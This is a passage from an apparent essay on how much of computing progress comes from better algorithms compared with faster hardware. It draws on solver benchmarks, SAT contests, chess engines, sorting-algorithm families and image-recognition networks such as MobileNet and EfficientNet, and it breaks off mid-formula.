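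Many programs cannot use the cores as fully as matrix multiplication can. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits the gain from parallel hardware. If that part takes a tenth of the time on one core, 18 cores make the program 1/(0.1 + 0.9/18), or 6.7, times as fast. According to Hennessy and Patterson, annual growth in processor performance on standard integer programs fell from a peak of 52% to 23%, then 12% and finally 3%. At that last rate, speed doubles in about 20 years. By the formula of Gottbrath and colleagues, waiting for a faster machine would then finish a calculation sooner only if it would take more than about 29 years on the current one.

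A faster clock was a substitute for tuning software because it sped up even inefficient code. Adding cores is closer to a complement to tuning, since the benefit depends on someone rewriting the program to use them.

Leiserson and colleagues concluded that further gains would have to come from what they call the top of the computing stack: software, algorithms and specialised hardware design. They expected these gains to be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. For instance, once a program reaches 42% of a machine's peak speed, as theirs did, even perfect tuning can make it at most 2.4 times faster. An organisation may also have to pay for months of engineering before it learns how large the gain is. Thompson, a co-author, observed that Google and Amazon were ahead of others, as one would expect given the size of their compute bills.

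### Matrix arithmetic in AI

Neural networks spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices. Researchers mostly write the networks in Python, but the Python code only specifies which matrices to multiply, and a tuned library does the arithmetic. So the use of Python doesn't mean AI could run 60,000 times as fast. *MAC Performance and Algorithmic Optimization in Matrix Multiplication Workloads* (2026) measured the difference between multiplying matrices in plain Python and in a tuned library.

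In its tests, NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, was more than 1,500 times as fast as simple loops on large inputs. *High Performance Matrix Multiplication* (Davis, 2025) found that Nvidia's library for graphics chips was faster than Davis's own code for the same kind of chip. So this inefficiency is mostly gone from AI, although chips in data centres still lose time in other ways, such as moving data, which a later section covers.

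With a good library in place, a large further gain requires either fewer operations or a different chip. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in blocks with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though with more additions. Three rounds of this remove a third of the multiplications. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014) reports that programmers have largely ignored such methods, even though they can be faster on ordinary processors. In *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication*, Dayton and Baker (2026) used some of Strassen's steps to finish in 80% of a standard library's time, with 2.25 times the memory. That saving is useful but very small compared with the gains from tuning.

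Specialised chips have brought much larger gains. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in service since 2015, has a grid of 256 by 256 small units that perform 65,536 multiplications and additions in each clock cycle, about 100 times as many as one core of an ordinary processor. It saves chip area and energy by using 8-bit numbers and simple control circuits. Simple control matters because fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times the energy of a simple operation such as an addition, according to *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. Hennessy and Patterson report that the TPU was on average 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and more than 80 times as energy-efficient across six of Google's common tasks for trained networks.

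Rapid improvement in general-purpose hardware had earlier discouraged chips of this kind, much as it discouraged tuning. Suppose a company spends three years designing a chip to be ten times as fast as today's processors. If processors improve by 52% a year, the chip is less than three times as fast as its competitors when it is released. If they improve by 3% a year, it is about nine times as fast.

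### The hardware lottery

Chips built for one kind of arithmetic also affect which ideas researchers pursue. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled large matrix multiplications badly. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, turned out to handle them well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

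Hooker fears that today's unfashionable ideas face a similar wait. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so companies design for methods that already have customers. Researchers then find those methods cheapest to use, which gives chip makers more reason to support them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to the Transformer, the design behind most language models, whose calculations are mostly matrix operations. It adds that the Transformer's good fit with GPUs doesn't mean that it lacks scientific value or that its rivals were better.

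Unstructured pruning, a good test of Hooker's argument, deletes individual weights that contribute little, leaving zeros scattered through the matrices. In an invented example, pruning removes 90% of the operations. The original network runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed, but the pruned one runs at only 2%, because the chip has to look up where the remaining weights are and cannot process them in regular blocks. The pruned network then takes two and a half times as long to do a tenth of the arithmetic. Hooker describes pruning as very successful at compressing networks but incompatible with the hardware of 2020. *A Survey on Efficient Training of Transformers* (2023) also found that such scattered zeros, called irregular sparsity, are often a poor fit for both ordinary processors and GPUs. *SLIDE* (2019) reports that an earlier attempt to skip unnecessary operations also failed to beat hardware-accelerated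 matrix multiplication in practice.

The best reply is that counting operations is the wrong way to measure efficiency. Hennessy and Patterson note that reading from even a small cache takes about 200 times the energy of adding two integers, and that reading from memory outside the chip takes far more. A method that saves arithmetic but fetches scattered data may therefore use a lot of energy on any chip that engineers can build with present memory, in which case its failure is not just bad luck. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) adds that a close match with hardware allows an algorithm to scale and so achieve better results. On this view, suitability for real machines is part of an algorithm's merit. Chip makers can also adapt. Hooker acknowledged that the first designs that supported sparsity were already on sale, and expected later ones to correct much of the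 bias against pruning.

This reply works well for pruning, which had obvious commercial value, but less well for unproven ideas. Hooker cites capsule networks, a design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on chips built for them, and few companies would pay to find out. The hardware lottery is a plausible account of how hardware affects the direction of research, but there is little evidence that the field has lost a better method because of it.

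Algorithmic progress is harder to measure when operation counts and running time disagree. The pruned network in the invented example is ten times as efficient as the original when judged by floating-point operations, but it takes longer to run. Researchers who choose methods by running time would reject it, and they will tend to keep methods that suit the chips they have.

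## Linear programming, satisfiability and chess: algorithms that kept pace with hardware

Windows could use up much of the gain from faster processors because customers wanted more from it than speed. Some other programs are chosen mainly for their speed. An airline needs planning software that finds a good crew schedule before the schedule is due, and chess programs play against a clock. Developers of such programs have competed on efficiency for decades, even as machines got faster, and in several of these fields algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware.

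Three of these fields have long records. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from its materials. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline sends. Satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and engineers use it to check chip designs. A chess program, or engine, searches possible moves and replies for the move that leads to the best position.

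### The 43-million-fold benchmark

In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Their evidence was a production-planning problem in linear programming. Over 15 years, the time needed to solve it fell from 82 years to one minute, a speedup of 43 million times. Faster processors made the solution about 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about 43,000 times faster again. On average, hardware speed rose by 58% a year, while the speed of the algorithms doubled every year.

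Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that the council generalised from a single example. That example was unusual even within linear programming. According to Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, a broader study of the years 1987 to 2001 attributed a speedup of about 1,000 times to machines and the same to algorithms. The speedup from better algorithms was therefore about 40 times as large for the planning problem as for linear programming in general.

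People tend to report such examples because the gain was large. Grace (2013) warned about this selection in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey that includes the planning problem. She put more trust in competitions, and her data on satisfiability show why. Among the problems one researcher picked to illustrate fast progress, one took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. In the regular competitions from 2007 to 2011, solving times for industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 19% a year on nearly unchanged hardware. They fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

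Grace's survey also covered chess, Go, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming and machine learning. She estimated that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as those from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this figure "with low confidence", and some of the evidence behind it is weak. Grace took the physics simulations from sources that had chosen them because their software had improved, and in factoring she could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

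### Twenty years of planning software

Koch and colleagues ran the best solvers of about 2001 and the best of 2020 on the same modern computer, and compared the fastest solver of each generation on each problem. To measure the gain from hardware, they ran the same code on an old Pentium III and on the modern computer. The table shows average gains over the two decades.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Per year |
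|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% |
| Linear programming algorithms | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer programming algorithms | 50 | 22% |

Algorithms thus improved somewhat more slowly than hardware in linear programming, but faster than hardware in mixed-integer programming. Koch and colleagues estimate that the two together sped up the solving of mixed-integer problems by about 42% a year, so a job that took 15 minutes in 2001 now takes about a second.

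These averages combine very different results. In a small sample that compared old solvers on the old machine with new solvers on the new one, the total speed-up ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. Solvers usually solve a mixed-integer problem by splitting it into smaller ones, which is called branching. On the problem with the largest speed-up, the old solver worked through 28,354 of these smaller problems in 32 hours, while the new solver needed only one and finished in less than three seconds.

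The factor of 50 also leaves out the problems on which progress was greatest. Of the 240 problems in a standard collection, 149 were too hard for any old solver to solve within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds. The speed-up on these problems cannot be calculated because nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

Counting each failure as if the solver had finished at the time limit makes the calculated speed-up depend largely on that limit. Koch and colleagues calculated a speed-up of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. With an added penalty for failures, the figure passed 8,000. They preferred to report the factor of 50 and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

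Such choices help to explain why published estimates disagree. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold machine-independent speedup in mixed-integer programming from 1991 to 2015. A comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver, found only a 68-fold speedup. The eight extra years cannot account for a more than 10,000-fold difference between the estimates. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the test problems within the time limit, so the comparison probably understated how slow it was. Commercial interests can also inflate estimates. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a 21-year benchmark of the field and had an incentive to find large gains.

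### New solvers on a computer from 1999

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) set up the comparison as a contest between two teams. One team had solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a computer bought in 2019, and the other had solvers from 2016 and 2019 running on a Pentium III from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. Fichte and colleagues also ran the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. The table shows how many problems each solver solved.

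| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The two groups tie at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

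The contest also suggests that faster hardware and better algorithms are complements. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Twenty years of hardware progress allowed old solvers to solve 27 more problems and new solvers to solve 97 more. The choice of test set may explain part of this difference, since many of its problems could be slightly too hard for either improvement alone.

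Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the styles of different periods, which removes differences in programming skill. Knuth's plain backtracking solver, a type that dominated in the early 1990s, tries values one by one and retreats when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so the faster hardware did not help. When a preliminary step simplified the formulas first, it solved 4 on the old computer and 45 on the new. A later design, which records the cause of each contradiction to avoid repeating it, went from 31 to 98.

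New solvers also depend on new hardware. MapleSat19 won the main SAT competition of 2019, but on the 1999 computer it solved only four more problems than Grasp, a solver 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, though they suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

### Chess engines forwards and backwards in time

Chess strength is commonly measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, and that noisy estimates were consistent with hardware accounting for half of that gain.

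The LessWrong user hippke tested the division between hardware and software more directly, by slowing a modern chess engine to the speed of older computers. The benchmark was Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, from 2020, estimated that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC. A more careful rerun, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, moved the date to 1997. PC engines of the time didn't reach that level until around 2006, so better algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress.

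hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the reverse test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor had become only eight times as fast in those years. That eightfold gain closed between 30% and 50% of the rating gap. The lower figure comes from matches between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate the gap between them, and the higher one from a list that rates many engines against one another.

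Over a longer period, the share due to hardware was smaller. Rebel 6, one of the strongest engines of the mid-1990s, was rated 2,415 on a Pentium of that time. On a modern machine it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest, which implies a rating of about 2,689. Rebel on its old computer was 1,215 points below Stockfish on a new one, and faster hardware accounted for 274 of those points, or 23%.

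According to hippke, hardware's share shrinks because extra compute brings diminishing returns. In tests of Stockfish 8, halving the compute lowered its rating by 14 points at the top of the range and by 335 at the bottom. So no fixed split between hardware and algorithms can hold for every period.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on which computer is used for the comparison. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered a prize for an experiment that would separate the effects of better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. The third effect counts as algorithmic progress if the old and new engines both run on a new computer, but much of it disappears if they both run on an old one.

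A rough calculation from hippke's figures suggests that this effect is large. On its Pentium, Rebel could examine about 90,000 positions per move. Limited to the same number, Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 2,870, some 460 points above Rebel. Letting Stockfish 8 examine as many positions as modern hardware allows adds about another 430 points. Hardware therefore accounts for nearly half of the gain if the engine is changed first, but less than a third if Rebel is sped up first. The calculation mixes two rating lists and ignores differences in how much work engines do per position.

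Some of the gains that hippke credits to algorithms also came from hardware used before the game, for training. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network that its developers train in advance. Someone replying to Christiano argued that modern Go engines are strong mainly because new hardware made neural networks practical, and that the engines' search methods come from much older research.

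### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

Sherry and Thompson studied 113 families of algorithms, collected from 57 textbooks, rather than single examples. The algorithms in each family give exact solutions to the same problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two points. Using more than 1,137 research papers, they traced how the worst-case number of steps had fallen since the first algorithm in each family.

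The size of such an improvement depends on the size of the input. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n × log2(n). Replacing the first with the second gives these gains:

| Items in the list | Steps, simple method | Steps, better method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
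| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million |

A single discovery thus accounts for a gain of 100 or of 33 million. When Sherry and Thompson compared the yearly improvement of algorithms with that of processors from 1978 to 2017, the result also changed with the size of the problem:

| Size of problem | Families that beat hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
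| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items. Nearly half of the families hardly improved, even for large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In those 14%, researchers had typically replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the input with one whose number of steps grows far more slowly. Algorithms therefore don't typically improve steadily at about the same rate as hardware.

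In ordinary software too, the gain from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a published Facebook method for estimating how close two friends are, which took about n⁴ steps for a person with n friends. With some thought, this was reduced to n², a 2,500-fold gain for someone with 50 friends and a 250,000-fold gain for someone with 500. The improvement probably corrected an oversight in the original method rather than advancing computer science, and it resembles the unused speed in matrix multiplication.

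Linear programming shows that worst-case step counts can mislead in practice. The ellipsoid method guarantees that the number of steps grows only moderately with problem size, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that nobody has made it work satisfactorily on real problems, whereas versions of the simplex method, which lack the guarantee, have done extremely well. Sherry and Thompson's measure would rank the ellipsoid method higher, even though the simplex method is better for most users. However, they checked whether better algorithms require more hidden work per item and found almost no such increase in the algorithm families they could reconstruct, about two-thirds of the total.

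Better hardware can raise the measured gain from an algorithm even if nobody improves the algorithm. A faster computer with more memory lets people sort a billion items instead of a million, which increases the speedup from the better sorting method from 50,000 times to 33 million times. Later experiments show the same dependence on scale in neural networks.

### Does hardware set the pace of algorithms?

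In 2013 Robin Hanson, who had seen Grace's findings before publication, asked why hardware and algorithms should improve at similar rates. Large companies make chips through closely coordinated internal research, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy one another. Hanson thought the similarity called for a common cause and considered several possible ones.

Hardware and algorithms are both digital, which makes them easier to reason about formally, but many other digital technologies have improved far more slowly. Chip designers and programmers both use software tools, but accounts of the two fields attribute little of their progress to those tools. Better algorithms might drive hardware progress, though Hanson had never heard the history of chips told that way. He favoured the view that hardware drives algorithms, because there may always be plenty of ideas for better algorithms,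 and faster computers let researchers try more of them.

Hanson later added a second way that faster hardware could lead to algorithmic progress. Researchers may already know a better algorithm whose overhead makes it impractical on slow computers. Suppose one method takes n² steps to process n items and another takes 1,000 × n. On a computer that can carry out 100,000 steps in the time available, the first method handles 316 items and the second only 100. On a computer 1,000 times as fast, the first handles 10,000 items and the second 100,000. Programmers would then switch to the second method, and a comparison of old and new software would show algorithmic progress even though the idea was already known.

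Linear programming offers some support for both mechanisms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises a history of the field in which more computing power let programmers implement more advanced algorithms. Koch and colleagues describe a problem with 29 million variables that no software could solve when its owners published it in 2008. The simplex method was unsuitable, and the alternative needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. In 2009 a researcher solved it in 139 days by keeping much of the data outside main memory. Newer software on a later machine with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours.

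From his main hypothesis Hanson drew a prediction. Serial hardware, which carries out one stream of instructions, had slowed since clock speeds stopped rising, while parallel hardware had not. Serial algorithms should therefore slow down too, and parallel ones should keep improving. The studies that Koch and colleagues collected, together with their own, allow a rough check:

| Algorithms and period | Gain | Per year |
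|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1987–2001 | 1,000 | 64% |
| Linear, 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Linear, 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| Mixed-integer, 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% |
| Mixed-integer, 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% |

Both kinds of solver in the table improved more slowly after the early 2000s, which seems to support Hanson, but progress in linear programming had already slowed by the late 1990s, when clock speeds were still rising quickly. Koch and colleagues mention limited theoretical progress and say that each new idea in the field now helps with fewer problems, which would slow progress whatever happened to hardware. The studies also used different test problems and time limits, so small differences between the rates mean little.

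Mixed-integer programming is clearer evidence against the prediction. Its algorithms improved by about 20% a year while the yearly gain of ordinary processors fell to 3%, by Hennessy and Patterson's figures. Koch and colleagues wrote that hardware gains had "gone mostly stale" while the solvers were still improving with every release.

The type of progress does not fit the prediction well either. Extra cores mainly help a solver work on several branches at once, whereas most of the new methods reduce the number of branches. Of 339 test problems, the old solvers could solve two without branching and the new ones could solve 25. Koch and colleagues concluded that hardware and algorithms now help each other less than they used to. However, the new solvers could use up to eight cores, so some of the factor of 50 must come from the extra cores rather than from better serial algorithms.

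Progress in satisfiability and chess shows little sign of slowing. In Grace's competition data, solving times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011, and she doubted that a change of machine in 2011 explained the difference. The gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13 was 32-fold, or 54% a year, but the later version uses a neural network, so the comparison is a poor test of serial methods.

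Theoretical progress on algorithms did not track hardware gains. Sherry and Thompson found that researchers improved 34% of the known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, even though processors made some of their fastest gains in the 1980s and 1990s. Faster computers may matter less for this kind of progress because a mathematician can often find a method with fewer steps without running a program. Some families also could not improve further because they had reached the theoretical limit.

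Parallel algorithms will provide a better test of Hanson's view. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips, which are bad at handling planning problems' matrices, which are mostly zeros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that researchers now use these chips effectively for linear programs. If this makes progress in linear programming speed up again, it would support his view.

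A rival explanation is that growing demand for computing funds both faster chips and better algorithms, without either causing the other. This fits the continued progress of mixed-integer solvers after processor improvements slowed, since airlines and factories still wanted better plans. It also fits the arrival of new solvers since 2019. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists ones from Cardinal Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo, some of which soon ranked among the best in benchmarks. These companies evidently expected returns from better algorithms even though ordinary processors were improving slowly.

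Which explanation is right matters for research policy. Hanson inferred that governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, because better algorithms would follow anyway. If demand drives progress in both, that inference fails, and funding algorithm research could bring gains that faster chips would not.

The similar rates that Hanson noticed may also need less explanation than he supposed. Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families improved at rates from zero to more than 1,000% a year, and changing the size of the problem moves many of them above or below the hardware trend. Grace studied fields in which people had measured progress, often because there had been a lot of it, and that selection may explain the similar rates as much as any link between chips and algorithms does. The satisfiability contest is better evidence for such a link, because new solvers gained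 far more from the new computer than old ones did.

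## Image recognition from 2012 onwards

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained one to read handwriting in 1989. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs in five to six days, using two graphics cards. An old method won once suitable chips existed, as in Hooker's account of the hardware lottery.

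The cards also limited the network's size. Each had 3 gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the network between the cards. They expected better results simply from waiting for faster cards and larger datasets, which would have meant relying on hardware and data instead of more efficient software. Researchers did get faster cards and build larger networks, but they also reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet.

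### The 44-fold estimate

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this reduction in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained their own AlexNet, which had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. Then they trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and recorded when each reached the same accuracy. Training compute is proportional to

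operations per image × images in the training set × passes through the training set.

Training AlexNet took 90 passes over the images at 0.77 billion operations per image, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, took 4 passes over the same images at 0.39 billion operations per image. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of (90 × 0.77)/(4 × 0.39), or 44, doubling about every 16 months. Hardware that doubled in performance every two years would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

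Small choices affect the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and stopping there would reduce the gain to a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a network's weights change during training, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient. On the other hand, they left out savings from less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips.

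### Which networks set the records

Five networks held the efficiency record after AlexNet, and the designers of all five worked within limits on compute. In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) kept most of their experiments to 1.5 billion operations per image so that their network, GoogLeNet, would be affordable to use. They also mentioned the growing importance of mobile computing. In *MobileNets*, Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017) designed their network for phones and other small devices. In *ShuffleNet*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) designed theirs for phones, drones and robots, with limits of 10 to 150 million operations.

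Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ShuffleNet V2*, revised that design to run faster on a phone chip and a graphics chip. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used an automated search that weighed accuracy against a target of 400 million operations. They called the result "mobile-size", though they were not targeting a particular device. The table gives Hernandez and Brown's measurements.

| Network | Passes | Operations per image (billions) | Gain over AlexNet | Built for phones |
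|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | No |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 | Partly |
| MobileNet (2017) | 11 | 0.57 | 11 | Yes |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 24 | 0.14 | 21 | Yes |
| ShuffleNet V2 (2018) | 20 | 0.14 | 25 | Yes |
| EfficientNet-B0 (2019) | 4 | 0.39 | 44 | Phone-sized |

Networks built for the highest accuracy did much worse by this measure. ResNet-50, a widely used large network from 2015, was only 2.2 times as efficient as AlexNet, and VGG-11 needed 38% more compute than AlexNet.

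However, AlexNet's accuracy had become a low target by then, which gave small networks an advantage. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, its efficiency at that target doubled. A comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy is fairer to large networks, and a slightly enlarged EfficientNet still reached that level with a tenth of the compute ResNet-50 needed. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that efficiency at that level doubled every 17 months, almost the same rate as at AlexNet's level.

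### Splitting a convolution in two

MobileNet's main saving came from doing each convolution in two cheaper steps. Inside a convolutional network, an image is a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers called channels, which record the features the network has detected there. One layer of MobileNet has 14 × 14 positions, with 512 channels coming in and 512 going out. In a standard convolution, every outgoing number depends on a patch of 3 × 3 positions in all 512 incoming channels. This takes

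3 × 3 × 512 × 512 × 14 × 14 = 462 million operations.

MobileNet first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel separately. This depthwise step combines neighbouring positions but never mixes channels, and it takes

3 × 3 × 512 × 14 × 14 = 0.9 million operations.

The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position, without using the neighbouring positions:

512 × 512 × 14 × 14 = 51.4 million operations.

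Together the two steps take 52.3 million operations, about a ninth of the original number. They cannot reproduce every standard convolution, so the network loses some accuracy. Across the whole network, Howard and colleagues cut the count from 4,866 million operations to 569 million, and accuracy on the first guess fell from 71.7% to 70.6%.

Nearly all the remaining work is in the pointwise step. Zhang and colleagues reduced this work by dividing the channels into groups and mixing them only within each group. With eight groups, the pointwise step in the example would take 6.4 million operations. ShuffleNet then reorders the channels so that each group in the next layer receives numbers from several earlier groups. Without this shuffle, the error rate of one version rose from 32.4% to 37.6%.

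Grouping began in 2012 as a way to spread AlexNet over two graphics cards, because memory was scarce. It later became a way to fit networks into phones.

### Scarce chips and plentiful ones

The designers' stated aims suggest that scarce hardware motivated much of this work. Chips in data centres were becoming faster and more plentiful, but phones still had too little computing power to run large networks. Tan and Le gave a similar reason for making large networks efficient. The most accurate network before theirs had 557 million parameters and had to be split across several chips, so they argued that, because memory was limited, further gains in accuracy would have to come from efficiency.

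A phone's limits apply to running a network, though, while the 44-fold gain is in training. These limits give designers a reason to reduce the operations per image, but no direct reason to reduce the number of training passes. Between AlexNet and EfficientNet-B0, operations per image fell by a factor of 2 and training passes by a factor of 22. Between AlexNet and ShuffleNet V2, operations per image fell by a factor of 5.5 and training passes by a factor of 4.5. Phone limits therefore explain a good part of ShuffleNet's gain but much less of EfficientNet's.

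Some of the faster learning came from research on larger networks. Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a network during training, and residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Batch normalisation cut the compute needed to train one earlier network 14-fold, and Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn at all without it. Residual connections helped researchers train very deep networks, which are practical only with plenty of compute. The designers of small networks then used both techniques.

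Designing a small network can also take a lot of hardware. An automated search like Tan and Le's tries out many candidate networks, but the 44-fold estimate includes only the final training run. Tan and Le searched at a small size and enlarged the result because searching among large networks would have required too much computation. Researchers wanted networks that could run on the limited hardware in phones, and the more powerful hardware in their laboratories helped them design those networks.

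Researchers also used efficient designs to build larger networks. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) compares networks by the operations needed to classify one image. Among networks that needed about as many operations as AlexNet, accuracy on the first guess rose from 56.5% in 2012 to 79.1% in 2019. But EfficientNet-L2, a much larger member of a family that began with a network small enough for a phone, needed more than 700 times as many operations as AlexNet. Here efficiency and hardware were complements, because a better design made it worthwhile to use more compute.

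Rising investment may have paid for both faster hardware and more efficient software, as demand may have done with planning software. Private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown thought growing investment was probably important for keeping up the pace of algorithmic progress.

### Fewer operations without less time

A version of ShuffleNet that matched AlexNet's accuracy with 18 times fewer operations ran only about 13 times as fast on a phone chip. Ma and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to the time chips spend moving data, which operation counts leave out. The table applies their method of counting data movement to the MobileNet layer above, on the assumption that the chip reads each input and weight once and writes each output once.

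| Step | Operations (millions) | Numbers moved (millions) | Operations per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | 462 | 2.56 | 181 |
| Depthwise | 0.9 | 0.21 | 4 |
| Pointwise | 51.4 | 0.46 | 111 |

The depthwise step does so little arithmetic on each number that a fast chip may spend most of its time waiting for data. Howard and colleagues partly allowed for this by leaving about 95% of the computation in pointwise steps, which a tuned matrix library can handle.

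*The Ramifications of Making Deep Neural Networks Compact* (2020) found that splitting large filters into smaller ones in Inception-V2, a successor to GoogLeNet, saved arithmetic but created more intermediate results to store. On one graphics chip, GoogLeNet could process 128 images at a time, but Inception-V2 ran out of memory.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of grouping while holding the number of operations constant. In the smallest networks they tried, going from one group to eight slowed a graphics chip from 2,451 batches of images a second to 634. A phone chip slowed much less, from 40 images a second to 28. Replacing one operation with a series of four smaller ones made the graphics chip more than three times slower but hardly affected the phone chip. Large parallel chips need large pieces of work to use their full capacity, so a network that is efficient on a phone can leave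 much of a graphics chip idle.

Software can also give an advantage to particular designs. Ma and colleagues describe a method that removed 75% of a network's operations but made it slower on a graphics chip, because Nvidia's library was tuned for the 3 × 3 convolutions in the original. Szegedy and colleagues had met the same obstacle in 2014. They had theoretical reasons to use networks with few, irregular connections, but judged that even a hundredfold reduction in arithmetic would not justify using them on existing machines. So they approximated such a network with regular blocks that the hardware handled well.

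Operation counts can also understate progress. In DawnBench, a competition for cheap and fast training, the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach about the same accuracy had fallen only tenfold in four years. The drop in cost reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilisation as well as better algorithms.

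### Compute, data and algorithms

Hernandez and Brown's method measures progress at one chosen accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a statistical model to the published results of 124 networks. In their model,

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D),

where C stands for effective compute, D for effective data, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Because the two terms multiply, extra compute cannot fully make up for a lack of data. Effective compute depends on the year and on physical compute:

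C = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute).

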